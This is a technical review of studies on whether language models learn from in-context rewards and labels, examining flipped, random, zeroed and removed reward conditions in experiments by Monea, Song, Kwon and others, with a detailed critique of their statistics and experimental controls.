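Other recent evidence is mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers newer architectures, including several models with only a little over a billion parameters, and reports that all of them improved at flipped tasks as examples were added, though improving is a weaker result than giving the flipped answer most of the time. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to answer "No" where "Yes" was right and vice versa. Only putting examples in the prompt worked badly,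 and training the weights on the reversed answers worked much better.

The label space matters even more than the early work suggested. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight descriptions of dogs and cats, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Every model's accuracy was between 0% and 12%. Several scored little more than 50% even with balanced labels, so the clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%. This could be sensible learning, since eight "cat" labels in a row suggest that the answer is always "cat". Liu also used a mixture of five meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "vex", which suggests no such rule, and the models still gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers.

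A model that answers with the flipped label can still have the right answer in its intermediate layers, which an experiment that looked only at its answers would miss. When Liu decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B, they ranked "dog" above "cat" nearly every time, even after eight "cat" labels. By the last layers the rate had fallen to 0%, compared with 49% for balanced labels.

### From labels to rewards

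The methods of these studies transfer easily to rewards. An experimenter can randomize or flip a reward much like a label, and experiments on feedback also use abstract labels. The findings, such as small models' disregard of labels, are harder to apply to rewards, because a label is the answer to an example, while a reward only judges an answer that someone has already given.

With two possible labels this makes little difference, since "wrong" beside "positive" means "negative". With 77 categories of bank queries, "wrong" rules out one category and leaves 76. Let $p$ be the probability that a learner assigned to its own answer before the verdict. Then "correct" provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information about the true label, and "wrong" provides $-\log_2(1-p)$. For a learner with no idea of the answer, this gives:

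| Possible labels | Bits from seeing the label | Bits from "correct" | Bits from "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 77 | 6.27 | 6.27 | 0.02 |

This learner would also receive a positive reward only once in 77 attempts on average. A language model usually guesses better than that. If it has narrowed a query down to two categories, a negative reward for one means the other is almost certainly right. How much a model can learn from a negative reward therefore depends heavily on its prior knowledge, and a good result with true rewards reflects both that knowledge and the rewards.

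Krishna Kumar's rotated news labels still define a rule that a model could learn, because every sports story gets the label "business", but flipped rewards on the 77 categories define no such rule. A flipped reward marks a right answer as wrong without naming an alternative, and it marks a wrong answer as right, which misleads the model as much as a false label would. The harm from flipping rewards therefore depends on how many of the attempts in memory were right.

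Rewards also take more work to use than labels. With correct labels, a model can do well by continuing the pattern in its prompt, because every example shows an input followed by the right answer. In a memory of scored attempts, right and wrong answers appear in the same position, and continuing the pattern would reproduce both. The model has to connect each reward with its attempt and decide whether to repeat that attempt or, if the reward is low, come up with something else.

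Liu's results suggest that this last step could be difficult, since the labels in a prompt can prevent the model from giving an answer it would otherwise give. The effect might be weaker in the chat models that many reward experiments use. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, the usual chat format reduced the gap between balanced and uniform labels to 18 points. Liu's prompts with one repeated label resemble a memory in which the model has given the same wrong category eight times, where only the word "wrong" beside each label indicates that the model should answer differently. Setting every reward to zero is less similar, because the model doesn't have to write the reward.

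## Inverted feedback in classification tasks

Monea and colleagues tested inverted feedback on classification tasks in a study that first appeared in October 2024 as *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*. They conclude that models learn from true feedback and that inverting or removing it leaves negligible gains. Their figures are less clear-cut, because under one procedure the model kept 38% of its improvement on one dataset and 60% on another after they inverted the feedback.

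### The task and the three procedures

In each task, the model sorts a stream of short texts into categories. Banking77 contains bank customers' questions in 77 categories. CLINC150 covers 150 kinds of request, and NLU covers 68 kinds of command to a household robot. TREC has 6 broad types of question, which TREC-fine divides into 50. Each stream contains 10,000 texts, except the two TREC streams, which contain 5,000 each.

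A program compares each answer with the dataset's label and writes a verdict in words. If the model answers "verify top up" to a question about changing a PIN, the verdict is "The answer 'verify top up' is wrong! You can do better!" The program never supplies the correct category, and the prompt doesn't list the possible ones, though the software restricts the model's output, presumably to valid category names.

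Every query is new, so the model can't rely on repeating old answers. It has to match the new query to a similar earlier one, or infer from the earlier queries how the categories divide up the subject. Monea and colleagues measure progress every 500 steps on 500 separate test queries.

They compare three main ways of building the memory:

- **Naive:** The prompt contains every earlier query, answer and verdict in order. After each new answer, the program adds another episode. If the memory outgrows the model's context window (the most text it can take in), the oldest episodes drop out.
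- **Naive+:** This works in the same way, except that the program throws away every episode with a wrong answer.
- **Stochastic:** The program again stores only right answers. For each new query it goes through the store and includes each episode with a probability of 10%, so the model sees a different memory every time.

The random sampling is meant to make the model explore. Under Naive, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, soon gave the same few labels to most of the banking queries. Small changes in a prompt often change a model's answer, so a new sample of episodes can lead the model to give a label it hasn't tried.

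These are Llama's final scores. The last column shows what it achieved when the examples in its prompt had correct labels from the dataset:

| Dataset | No memory | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | Correct labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 17.2% | 10.4% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 84.6% |
| CLINC150 | 24.6% | 29.2% | 83.6% | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| NLU | 33.8% | 32.2% | 57.8% | 70.6% | 84.4% |
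| TREC | 47.6% | 41.2% | 74.4% | 83.6% | 87.2% |
| TREC-fine | 23.8% | 29.0% | 61.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |

Naive does barely better than having no memory, and sometimes worse. The other two procedures work well, but both select by reward by default. Sampling matters more for some models than for others. In the first version of the study, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 1% on Banking77 with the filter alone and 59% with both the filter and sampling. Larger models also end with higher scores. With Stochastic, Qwen2.5 scores 36.4% on Banking77 at 500 million parameters and 79.4% at 72 billion.

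### What happens when the verdicts change

Monea and colleagues ran Naive and Stochastic with six kinds of feedback on two of the datasets to find out what the verdicts contribute. The starting scores and the filtered results match those of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first four conditions below, the memory keeps both right and wrong answers, so they are not selected by reward.

| Feedback | Banking77, Naive | Banking77, Stochastic | CLINC150, Naive | CLINC150, Stochastic |
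|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before any feedback* | *15–16%* | *17.2%* | *9.2%* | *24.6%* |
| True verdicts | 18.4% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 58.2% |
| 10% of verdicts inverted | 17.4% | 39.4% | 14.6% | 58.6% |
| All verdicts inverted | 9.8% | 28.2% | 9.8% | 44.8% |
| No verdicts | 3.4% | 30.8% | 5.6% | 38.8% |
| Only right answers kept | 64.8% | 66.0% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| Only wrong answers kept | 6.0% | 21.4% | 8.2% | 20.8% |

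The claim of negligible gains fits the Naive columns. With inverted verdicts, the model ended below its starting score on Banking77 and less than a point above it on CLINC150. But with true verdicts, Naive gained only about 3 points on Banking77 and 8 on CLINC150, so inverting them could remove little improvement.

It doesn't fit the Stochastic columns. On Banking77, true verdicts added 28.6 points and inverted ones added 11.0, or 38% as much. On CLINC150, the gains were 33.6 and 20.2 points, or 60% as much. Without any verdicts, the model kept 48% of the gain on Banking77 and 42% on CLINC150. In the first version, Monea and colleagues acknowledged "some level of learning" in these conditions but called it relatively minimal and attributed it to the domain effect of merely seeing relevant examples. That explanation may well be right, but 40% to 60% of the original gain isn't negligible.

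The shares change little when calculated from total mistakes instead of the last test score. A model that stayed at its starting accuracy would make about 8,280 mistakes over the 10,000 banking queries. The actual model made 5,943 with true verdicts and 7,047 with inverted ones, so inverted verdicts prevented 53% as many mistakes as true ones. The same calculation for CLINC150 gives 59%.

In the inverted condition, the model got about 70% of the banking queries wrong, so it received positive feedback on a wrong answer in roughly 7,000 of its 10,000 episodes and negative feedback on a right answer in the other 3,000. A model that followed this feedback should have ended up below its starting score, but this one finished 11 points above it.

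### What the verdicts do contribute

There is still good evidence that the reward field helps the model. Under Stochastic, scores were 15.0 points higher on Banking77 and 19.4 points higher on CLINC150 with true verdicts than with no verdicts, and there was no filter to explain the difference. With 500 test queries, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points.

The comparison between inverted and missing verdicts is harder to interpret. A model that treated the verdicts as true should do worse with inverted verdicts than with none. With inverted verdicts, the model did 2.6 points worse on Banking77, which could be due to chance, but 6 points better on CLINC150. Perhaps it detected that some of the verdicts were false, since "declined transfer" is a reasonable label for a complaint about a declined transfer. Or the inverted verdicts may have led it to try more categories, which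 would give it a more varied memory.

Under Stochastic, the improvement on Banking77 comes in three steps. A memory of answers without rewards raises the score by 13.6 points, adding true rewards raises it by another 15.0, and removing the wrong answers raises it by another 20.2. On CLINC150, the steps are 14.2, 19.4 and 23.2 points. Reading the reward therefore accounts for about a third of the total improvement on each dataset, and removing wrong answers accounts for the largest share. None of the six conditions keeps only the right answers and omits their rewards, so the results don't show how much the positive rewards still add.

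These figures are less certain than the sampling error suggests. Naive with true verdicts scored 29.2% on CLINC150 in the main experiment but 17.0% in this one. The scores before any feedback also differ (24.6% and 9.2%), even though the memory is empty at that point, so something in the prompt or the software must have changed. Naive+ scored 43% on Banking77 in the study's first version and 64.8% in the current one. The Stochastic conditions, however, share the same starting scores, and the 13- to 19-point gaps between true verdicts and inverted or missing ones are probably too big to be chance. I'd put less weight on the exact retained shares.

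### A few wrong verdicts

Inverting 10% of the feedback under Stochastic lowered the model's score by 6.4 points on Banking77 and did not lower it on CLINC150. Monea and colleagues conclude that learning is somewhat robust to noise, but they describe the test as an initial one.

If harm were proportional to the number of false verdicts, inverting a tenth of the verdicts would do a tenth of the damage of full inversion, which is less than 2 points on either dataset. The loss on Banking77 was larger, though only about twice its standard error. There is reason to expect disproportionate harm early in a run, when most answers are wrong. If 20 of 100 answers are right, for example, inverting a random tenth of the verdicts means that 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones are praised, so almost a third of the praise is false. The same error rate does less damage later, when the model is right more often.

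This test kept both right and wrong answers in the memory. If a filter kept only answers marked correct, mistaken verdicts would also determine which episodes the model sees, and 8 of the 26 episodes in this example would be wrong answers presented as correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well Naive+ or standard Stochastic would work with unreliable users.

### Labels without meanings

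The names of the categories give the model a great deal of help. Llama gets 17% of the banking queries right before any feedback, because a name like "declined transfer" describes the queries that belong there. It may also recognize which of its past answers were sensible without looking at the verdicts. As in the experiments with "foo" and "bar", Monea and colleagues removed this help by replacing the names with abstract labels. Here are Llama's results:

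| Dataset with abstract labels | Start (Naive+) | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | Correct labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 45.4% | 35.0% | 78.0% |
| CLINC150 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 16.2% | 88.6% |
| NLU | 1.0% | 2.8% | 47.6% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| TREC | 11.8% | 8.6% | 79.0% | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| TREC-fine | 8.0% | 3.0% | 14.4% | 25.8% | 61.2% |

On CLINC150, Naive+ raises the model's accuracy from 0.8%, about the rate of random guessing among 150 labels, to 27.6%. The model could not have learned in pretraining which arbitrary label belongs to which kind of request, so this is task learning. Monea and colleagues also report, in a footnote without a plot, no gain on these tasks when they remove the rewards.

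Abstract labels are a cleaner test of whether the reward matters. When labels have real names, the model's earlier guesses are sensible, so remembering them can help with the next query even without verdicts. With abstract labels, the guesses are arbitrary, and only the verdicts show which ones are correct. The 13 or 14 points that Llama gained without verdicts on the ordinary versions therefore probably depended on the meaning of the names.

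The results of removing the reward don't establish that the model uses it, because Naive+ and standard Stochastic select episodes by reward, and removing it also disables that filter. Naive has no such filter, so the model has to use the reward itself, and it fails with abstract labels. Llama never finished above 8.6%, and a Gemini model never above 1.8%.

Naive's failure isn't conclusive either, because verdicts can do little to help a model that keeps repeating a few labels. A better experiment would use Stochastic's random sampling with abstract labels, keep the wrong answers in memory, and compare true, inverted and missing verdicts. The published tables don't include that combination. The strongest evidence that the model responds to the reward comes from tasks with ordinary label names. Its need for the reward is best supported by other tasks, but in those a filter, rather than the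 model, may be using the reward.

Much of the difficulty is in finding the first right answers. With Naive+, the Gemini model reached 90.0% on the six abstract TREC labels but only 14.4% on the 150 labels of CLINC150. When the prompt also included exemplars, which give the model information about the possible labels, its CLINC150 score rose to 81.8%. Part of this gain came directly from the exemplars, since the model started that run at 35.6%.

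Final scores can also be misleading. On the abstract banking task, Llama under Naive+ made fewer mistakes with exemplars than without them (4,704 versus 7,164), but its final score was lower (17.8% versus 45.4%). Its performance with exemplars must therefore have deteriorated badly late in the run.

### Why "wrong" teaches so little

Monea and colleagues believe that language models learn poorly from negative verdicts, which is one reason they give for filtering them out. With the Stochastic method, a memory of only wrong answers left Llama at 21.4% on Banking77 and 20.8% on CLINC150, close to where it started. Adding wrong answers to a memory of right ones cut Llama's score by more than 20 points on both datasets.

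They point out that a negative verdict contains little information when there are many labels. That explains why wrong answers don't help much, but not why they do harm, since a learner could ignore them. The wrong answers also don't seem to have crowded out the right ones. By the end of the Banking77 run with both verdicts, the model had given about 4,060 right answers, so a 10% sample would contain about 406 of them. With only right answers kept, the sample would contain about 539, a modest difference to explain a 20-point gap in accuracy. More likely, the model partly imitates the wrong answers in front of it, despite the verdicts beside them.

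There is evidence that models can use mistakes in other settings. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) tested mathematical reasoning with prompts that showed incorrect answers alongside correct ones. On average, models did better when the prompt omitted explanations of the errors. Showing both kinds of answer also worked better than adding more varied problems with their answers. But those models could find the mistake by comparing the two answers, whereas in the classification experiments the right label is missing and the model has to come up with an alternative.

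Monea and colleagues suggest that models may be able to learn from mistakes only if they reason about them explicitly. The models they tested output a label immediately, without a chance to reason first. The result may not hold for newer models that write out their reasoning before answering.

### Later work on the same question

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) reuses these experiments most directly. It takes the prompts and baseline procedures for Banking77 and TREC, again with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compares the language models with simple numerical algorithms. One of these, LinUCB, represents the meaning of each query as a list of numbers. It keeps a separate linear model of the expected reward for each category and updates it from observed rewards. Such algorithms often matched or beat the language models when the categories were similar in meaning,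 at a fraction of the cost.

Berdica and colleagues compared algorithms under true rewards, so their study isn't a replication of the inversion result, but it is relevant to Naive's failure. A simple algorithm can learn these categories from right-or-wrong feedback alone, negative feedback included, so the feedback must contain enough information. The language model's difficulty is in exploring and in using that information.

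Kwon and colleagues address the original question more directly and reach the opposite conclusion about rewards. They don't cite this study, and they write that nobody had tested whether in-context learning can play the role of reinforcement learning. The 2024 experiments with inverted and missing verdicts had already tested this, though incompletely. Both groups agree that models learn little from failed attempts, but Kwon and colleagues' models retry the same task, whereas the models in this study meet a new query each time.

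## Repeated attempts with every reward set to zero

In *Reward Is Enough* (Song et al., ICLR 2026), a model attempts the same problem dozens of times. Unlike Monea and colleagues' best methods, this one keeps every failure in the prompt, because Song and colleagues consider learning from failure part of reinforcement learning. They report that the model does worse without rewards, but their main test of this sets every reward to zero, which also signals to the model that all its attempts failed. A smaller experiment, in which the model guesses the abstracts of papers it has never seen, is better evidence that the model uses the reward.

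### The loop

The memory holds as many scored attempts as fit in the model's context window. In the Preset version, the program alternates between telling the model to try something new (exploration) and telling it to aim for a higher reward (exploitation). In the Autonomous version, the model chooses between the two each time.

Song and colleagues deliberately kept the rest of the procedure simple. The program doesn't select or reorder attempts by reward, change how randomly the model samples its answers, or add written criticism. Selection by outside code therefore can't explain why the responses themselves get better.

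Besides the effects of memory length and missing rewards, the paper's "duck test" includes two more resemblances to reinforcement learning: the model increases its reward, and it balances exploration with exploitation. The balance is weak evidence because, in Preset, the program decides when the model explores. On one task, the success rate rises and falls as the program alternates between instructions to explore and to exploit. The model also doesn't seem to need the balance, since a version that always tells it to exploit performs about as well as the two main versions.

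### Results with true rewards

In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic, and it scores its own steps. A step gets 3 if the model is sure that 24 is still reachable, 1 if it thinks so but is not sure, and 0 if it considers 24 impossible. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini works through 30 science tasks, and the simulation gives rewards for completing subgoals, up to a total of 100.

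| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, best return |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (repeated separate tries) | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion (written reflections on earlier tries) | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its work) | 47% | 83 |
| Preset | 90% | 88 |
| Autonomous | 84% | 87 |

In the Game of 24 figures, a problem counts as solved if any of 50 attempts succeeded. Preset's advantage over other methods is much larger in Game of 24 than in ScienceWorld, where it beats Self-Refine by only 5 points.

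In the creative writing task, GPT-4.1 writes a passage of four short paragraphs, each ending with a sentence chosen at random from a pool. It also scores the passage's coherence from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a fixed reference paragraph. For the final evaluation, an automated judge compared pairs of passages, with a correction for length. It chose the new method's passages over Reflexion's 59% of the time, over Self-Refine's 86% and over Best-of-N's 94%. Unlike the best-so-far figures in the table, this comparison used the new method's 50th passage, whatever its score. Best-of-N lost even though it could submit its highest-scoring passage out of 50, so a lucky pick can't explain the result.

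The study also covers open models and two mathematics competitions for high-school students, AIME and HMMT, with a separate reward model grading the answers. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B went from 22.5% to 46.7% on AIME and from 9.1% to 33.3% on HMMT. Song and colleagues say that their method consistently outperforms Reflexion and Self-Refine, but their results include several ties and two losses. With reasoning on, for example, Qwen scored 80% on AIME with their method and 83.3% with Self-Refine. The methods' scores are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each competition had 30 problems and that this difference is one problem.

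These results are good evidence for keeping a memory of scored attempts, but none of the rival methods keeps the same memory without the scores. The ablations, which each remove or change one part of the method, come closer to that comparison.

### The ablations

| Version | What changes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero rewards | Every reward in the prompt becomes 0 | Worse |
| Short context | The memory holds only the latest three attempts | Worse |
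| Exploration only | The prompt omits rewards and always asks for something different | Significantly worse |
| Exploitation only | The prompt keeps rewards and always asks for a higher one | Among the best |
| No instruction | The prompt keeps rewards but omits both instructions | Not listed among the best |

Song and colleagues show these results only as curves, without figures for the size of any drop. They report a drop when the reward is "absent" but don't discuss the zero-reward version separately. They do give numbers for a related experiment, in which limiting Qwen3-32B's context to 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000 lowered its AIME score from 46.7% to 40%, or by two problems out of 30. This supports the claim that a longer memory helps, but a longer memory would also help if the model were imitating.

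They emphasise the exploration-only result, which they take as proof that the full method does more than produce varied answers and keep the best one. Variety alone could plausibly help a lot in the Game of 24. GPT-4.1 solves 6% of problems with one plain try. If its chance were 6% on every problem, 50 independent tries would solve about 95% of them. Best-of-N solved only 49%, so on many problems the model must have almost no chance and keep making similar mistakes. Showing it those mistakes might be enough to make it try something else.

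The exploration-only version makes that explanation less likely, since it asks for variety and still does worse. But besides removing the rewards, it also differs from the full method by never asking for a good answer based on the earlier ones. A model that must always try something different can't fix the last step of an attempt that nearly worked. To isolate the effect of the reward, the experiment would have to remove the scores but still ask the model to improve on its best earlier attempts.

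### What a row of zeros tells the model

The zero-reward version changes only the numbers, so it comes closer to isolating the reward. One of the published example prompts shows what the change does. The numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and one of the attempts in the memory goes like this:

| Step | Numbers left | True reward | Zero-reward version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 | 0 |
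| 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The true rewards show where the attempt went wrong. The first two steps are fine, but the attempt then adds 6 and 4, when multiplying them would give 24. When every reward is set to zero, the two good steps are marked as worthless too. A model that relies on these rewards will abandon a solution that needed only one correction.

As with flipped rewards, a clear drop in performance would be evidence that the model responds to the reward, but not that true rewards are better than no rewards.

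The zeros also conflict with the exploitation instruction, which is to get higher rewards than before. When every reward is zero, the model has no best attempt to build on, so the natural way to follow the instruction is to try something unlike all the earlier attempts. In creative writing, zero is below the judge's 1-to-10 scale, although a model that has seen only zeros cannot infer this.

The rewards in the Game of 24 also contain no outside information, because GPT-4.1 produces them itself by checking its work one step at a time. If performance drops without them, the model could be benefiting from having these checks saved in its prompt. That would still be a use of the reward, but it wouldn't show that the model can learn something from a reward that it couldn't have worked out by itself.

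ScienceWorld's rewards do come from outside the model, but setting them to zero presumably leaves other feedback in the memory, since the ablation changes only the rewards. The memory includes the simulation's replies, such as "The stove is now activated", and a statement of whether the task succeeded or failed. A model could still learn from this text which actions worked, so the drop in performance might understate how much the model depends on feedback in general.

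Plotting the best score so far makes the size of any drop harder to judge. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. After 50 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. With a 1% chance per try, it is about 39%, so a difference of one percentage point per try looks much larger in the plot. The plot can also hide a difference, since a model that finds a solution once and then loses it looks as good as one that repeats it every time. An appendix avoids this problem by also plotting the score of each attempt, but again without reporting the numbers.

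None of the ablations flips or randomizes the rewards, though an appendix experiment randomizes them to measure the effect on the model's attention, not its performance. Permuting the true rewards would have been particularly useful because, unlike setting them all to zero, it doesn't mark every attempt as a failure. Kwon and colleagues later tested flipped, random and no-reward conditions, including on ScienceWorld, and found that the improvement barely changed.

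### Guessing the abstracts of unseen papers

For another test, Song and colleagues chose 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model sees only a paper's title and has to write its abstract. The reward is ROUGE-recall, a measure of how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. They use the same measure to report the results:

| Method | ROUGE-recall |
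|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 separate tries | 0.44 |
| Self-Refine | 0.45 |
| Reflexion | 0.46 |
| Scored attempts in the prompt | 0.59 |

The other methods soon stopped improving, while the one with scored attempts kept improving over 200 rounds.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the model uses the reward, because the attempts contain so little information about which of them is best. Suppose a title mentions predicting protein shapes, and one draft describes a diffusion model while another describes a graph network. Both are plausible, and a model that has never seen the paper can't tell which is right by rereading its drafts. If the first scores 0.47 and the second 0.43, the model has a reason to keep diffusion and change something else. In the Game of 24, it could instead find the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

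Picking the best draft doesn't explain the result either. Choosing one of 1,024 candidates conveys at most 10 bits of information about the real abstract, and it doesn't improve the chosen draft. Two hundred scores can convey much more if the model can work out which changes in wording raised them.

But a model can also raise ROUGE-recall by writing more, because recall counts how much of the real abstract the draft covers and doesn't penalise extra words. If the real abstract has 150 words and the measure counts single words, going from 0.44 to 0.59 means matching about 22 more of them. A longer draft that mentions several possible methods and adds standard phrases about experiments and results could match many of those words without any feedback. A model with dozens of old drafts in its prompt might well combine them into longer ones, while separate tries would stay at their usual length.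 Song and colleagues mention no limit on length and don't report how long the abstracts became.

Self-Refine is some evidence against this explanation, because it also has the model revise repeatedly, without the outside reward, and its score stalled at 0.45. But in Self-Refine the model works from its own criticism and isn't told to make each draft different from all the earlier ones, so it might be less likely to accumulate new words.

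The experiment lacks a control run with the same memory, instructions and 200 rounds, but with the scores shuffled among the drafts. Both runs should also have the same word limit. If the model learns from the scores, its drafts should still improve in the run with true scores, while those in the shuffled run should stay close to what it can write from the title alone. If the drafts improve in both runs, the improvement comes from accumulating drafts. A run with flipped scores would also help, since a model that tries to earn the higher false scores should write drafts less like the real abstract.

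## Repeated attempts with rewards flipped, random or removed

In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published several of the controls that the zero-reward experiment lacked. They had models retry programming problems and science tasks with true, flipped, random or removed rewards, and the models improved about as much in every case. True rewards are therefore unlikely to have a large benefit on these tasks. The experiments could have missed a moderate benefit, because the measurements were noisy and many of the problems probably couldn't have shown one.

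### A growing memory

The main experiment uses Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Two of them, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are collections of short Python problems, and the third, ScienceWorld, consists of science tasks. The model starts each task with an empty memory and makes 50 attempts at a programming problem or 10 at a science task. Kwon and colleagues ran everything three times with different random seeds.

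In ScienceWorld, the prompt contains every past episode. For the programming problems, it contains at most ten past attempts. Once there are more, the software draws ten at random for each new prompt, ignoring their rewards. Because of this limit, the prompt stops growing after the tenth attempt, and any later improvement has to come from better code entering the pool.

The plots show the score of each new attempt, not the best score so far, so lucky attempts can't accumulate in them. This is how each condition did:

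- **True rewards:** The model did clearly better than the no-memory baseline on all three benchmarks.
- **Flipped rewards:** The model stayed well above the baseline. Its curve was closer to the one for true rewards than to the baseline, so the retained share was more than half. On the two programming benchmarks it was slightly below true rewards.
- **Random rewards:** The curve matched the one for true rewards, within the variation between seeds.
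- **Removed rewards:** The curve again stayed close to the one for true rewards and rose in the same way.

Most of the gain remained when the rewards were flipped, so the model can't have improved only by using the rewards. Kwon and colleagues interpret the slight drop under flipped rewards as a sign that the model reads the reward, but that the reward has little effect on its performance.

In a repeat of the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, true, flipped and random rewards again gave similar results. Flipping hurt performance on ScienceWorld more when words such as "failure" and "success" replaced the numbers, so the small effect of numerical rewards may be partly due to how they are written in the prompt.

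The rewards did contain useful information. In a further experiment on the programming problems, the software used them to choose which attempts to put in the prompt. The model did better with the highest-scoring attempts than with the lowest-scoring ones. Random selection was slightly worse than picking the best, but the difference was within the variation between seeds. So on these problems, selecting by reward may help mostly by keeping the worst attempts out.

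### How large a benefit could have gone unnoticed

Kwon and colleagues also compared the scores from the last episode statistically. For each task, they averaged the three seeds and subtracted the score with changed rewards from the score with true ones, which gave 40 differences per comparison. Programming scores run from 0 to 1. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| Benchmark | True minus random | True minus removed |
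|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | +0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |
| MBPP+ | +0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | +0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | +1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |

Every interval includes zero, and the smallest p-value is 0.42. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, led to the same conclusion. In ScienceWorld, scores with true and random rewards differed in one of the ten episodes at p = 0.04, but the difference was not significant after correcting for testing ten episodes.

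Pairing by task was a good choice because averaging over all tasks first and then comparing three seeds would have hidden the variation between tasks and made the intervals too narrow. Kwon and colleagues also caution that their result doesn't prove that rewards have no effect.

The intervals are wide, however. For true against removed rewards on HumanEval+, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. A real benefit would have to be about 13 points for an experiment of this size to detect it four times out of five. On ScienceWorld, it would have to be about 12 points. The 15- and 19-point benefits that Monea and colleagues found in two classification tasks lie outside all four programming intervals, so an effect that large is unlikely here, but a 5-point effect is entirely possible.

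Much of the noise comes from using only the last episode. Each programming score in the test is based on three pieces of code, one per seed, and the score difference between true and removed rewards on HumanEval+ has a standard deviation of about 0.29 across problems. The experiment produced 50 attempts per problem, so averaging the last ten would probably have narrowed the intervals without any new runs.

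Whether a possible benefit is small also depends on the model's total gain. Kwon and colleagues claim that even the upper end of each interval is a small fraction of the improvement over the baseline, but they only plot that improvement, without giving a number. On HumanEval+, a benefit of 0.130 would be a fifth of the total if the model gained 0.65, but more than half if it gained 0.25.

Another of the paper's experiments makes the claim doubtful for MBPP+. When the same model received ten attempts from the end of its growing-memory runs, its mean score was 0.245. If it scored about the same at the end of those runs, it gained at most 0.245, and presumably less because the baseline would have passed some tests. The upper end of the interval for removed rewards is 0.091, which is at least 37% of such a gain. The data are therefore compatible with rewards providing none of the improvement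 or more than a third of it.

The table of tests also doesn't compare true and flipped rewards, although flipping is the strongest of the three changes and the only one with a visible drop. The same 40 problems would provide the data. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether the drop on the programming benchmarks is real or how large it might be.

### The same five attempts in every prompt

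Kwon and colleagues also ran the fixed-memory experiment described earlier, so that changing the rewards would not also change the attempts. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. Each score is an average over 15 new answers.

They then sorted the pairs by comparing four average scores:

- **No improvement:** The score with true rewards was lower than the baseline.
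- **Reward-agnostic improvement:** True rewards beat the baseline, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well as true ones.
- **Reward-sensitive improvement:** True rewards beat the baseline, random rewards and flipped rewards.

By this rule, 213 pairs (59.2%) showed no improvement, 133 (36.9%) improved regardless of reward, and only 14 (3.9%) were reward-sensitive. These are the totals for each model over both benchmarks:

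| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |

The low number of reward-sensitive pairs looks like strong evidence against an effect, but much of it comes from the way the rule works. Some invented scores make this easier to see:

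| Baseline | True | Random | Flipped | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No improvement |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Reward-agnostic |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Reward-agnostic |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Reward-sensitive |

In the first row, the model can't improve because its score is already perfect. The written rule doesn't cover a tie with the baseline, but the three categories add up to 360, so such ties presumably count as no improvement. The second row shows a ceiling effect, since the attempts alone raise the score to its maximum and rewards can't raise it further. In the third row, flipped rewards turn a large gain into a loss, as expected from reinforcement learning. The problem still counts as reward-agnostic because random rewards happened to do as well as true ones. The last row counts as reward-sensitive because of one extra correct answer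 out of 15.

### Why ties matter

The 213 pairs without improvement provide little evidence about the reward's effect, since there was no gain the reward could have caused. True rewards were strictly best in 14 (9.5%) of the remaining 147 pairs, where the memory helped.

If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still be strictly best in at least a third of such pairs, or 49 here. So either true rewards lowered scores or ties were very common. Ties are the more plausible explanation because the rule counts every tie between true rewards and the better of the other two as reward-agnostic.

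A rough calculation shows how common ties may have been. If rewards had no effect and true rewards won a third of the untied pairs, the 14 wins would imply 42 untied pairs and 105 tied ones. If rewards had a strong effect and true rewards won two-thirds of the untied pairs, there would be 21 untied pairs and 126 tied ones. The 14 wins are therefore consistent with either no effect or a strong one.

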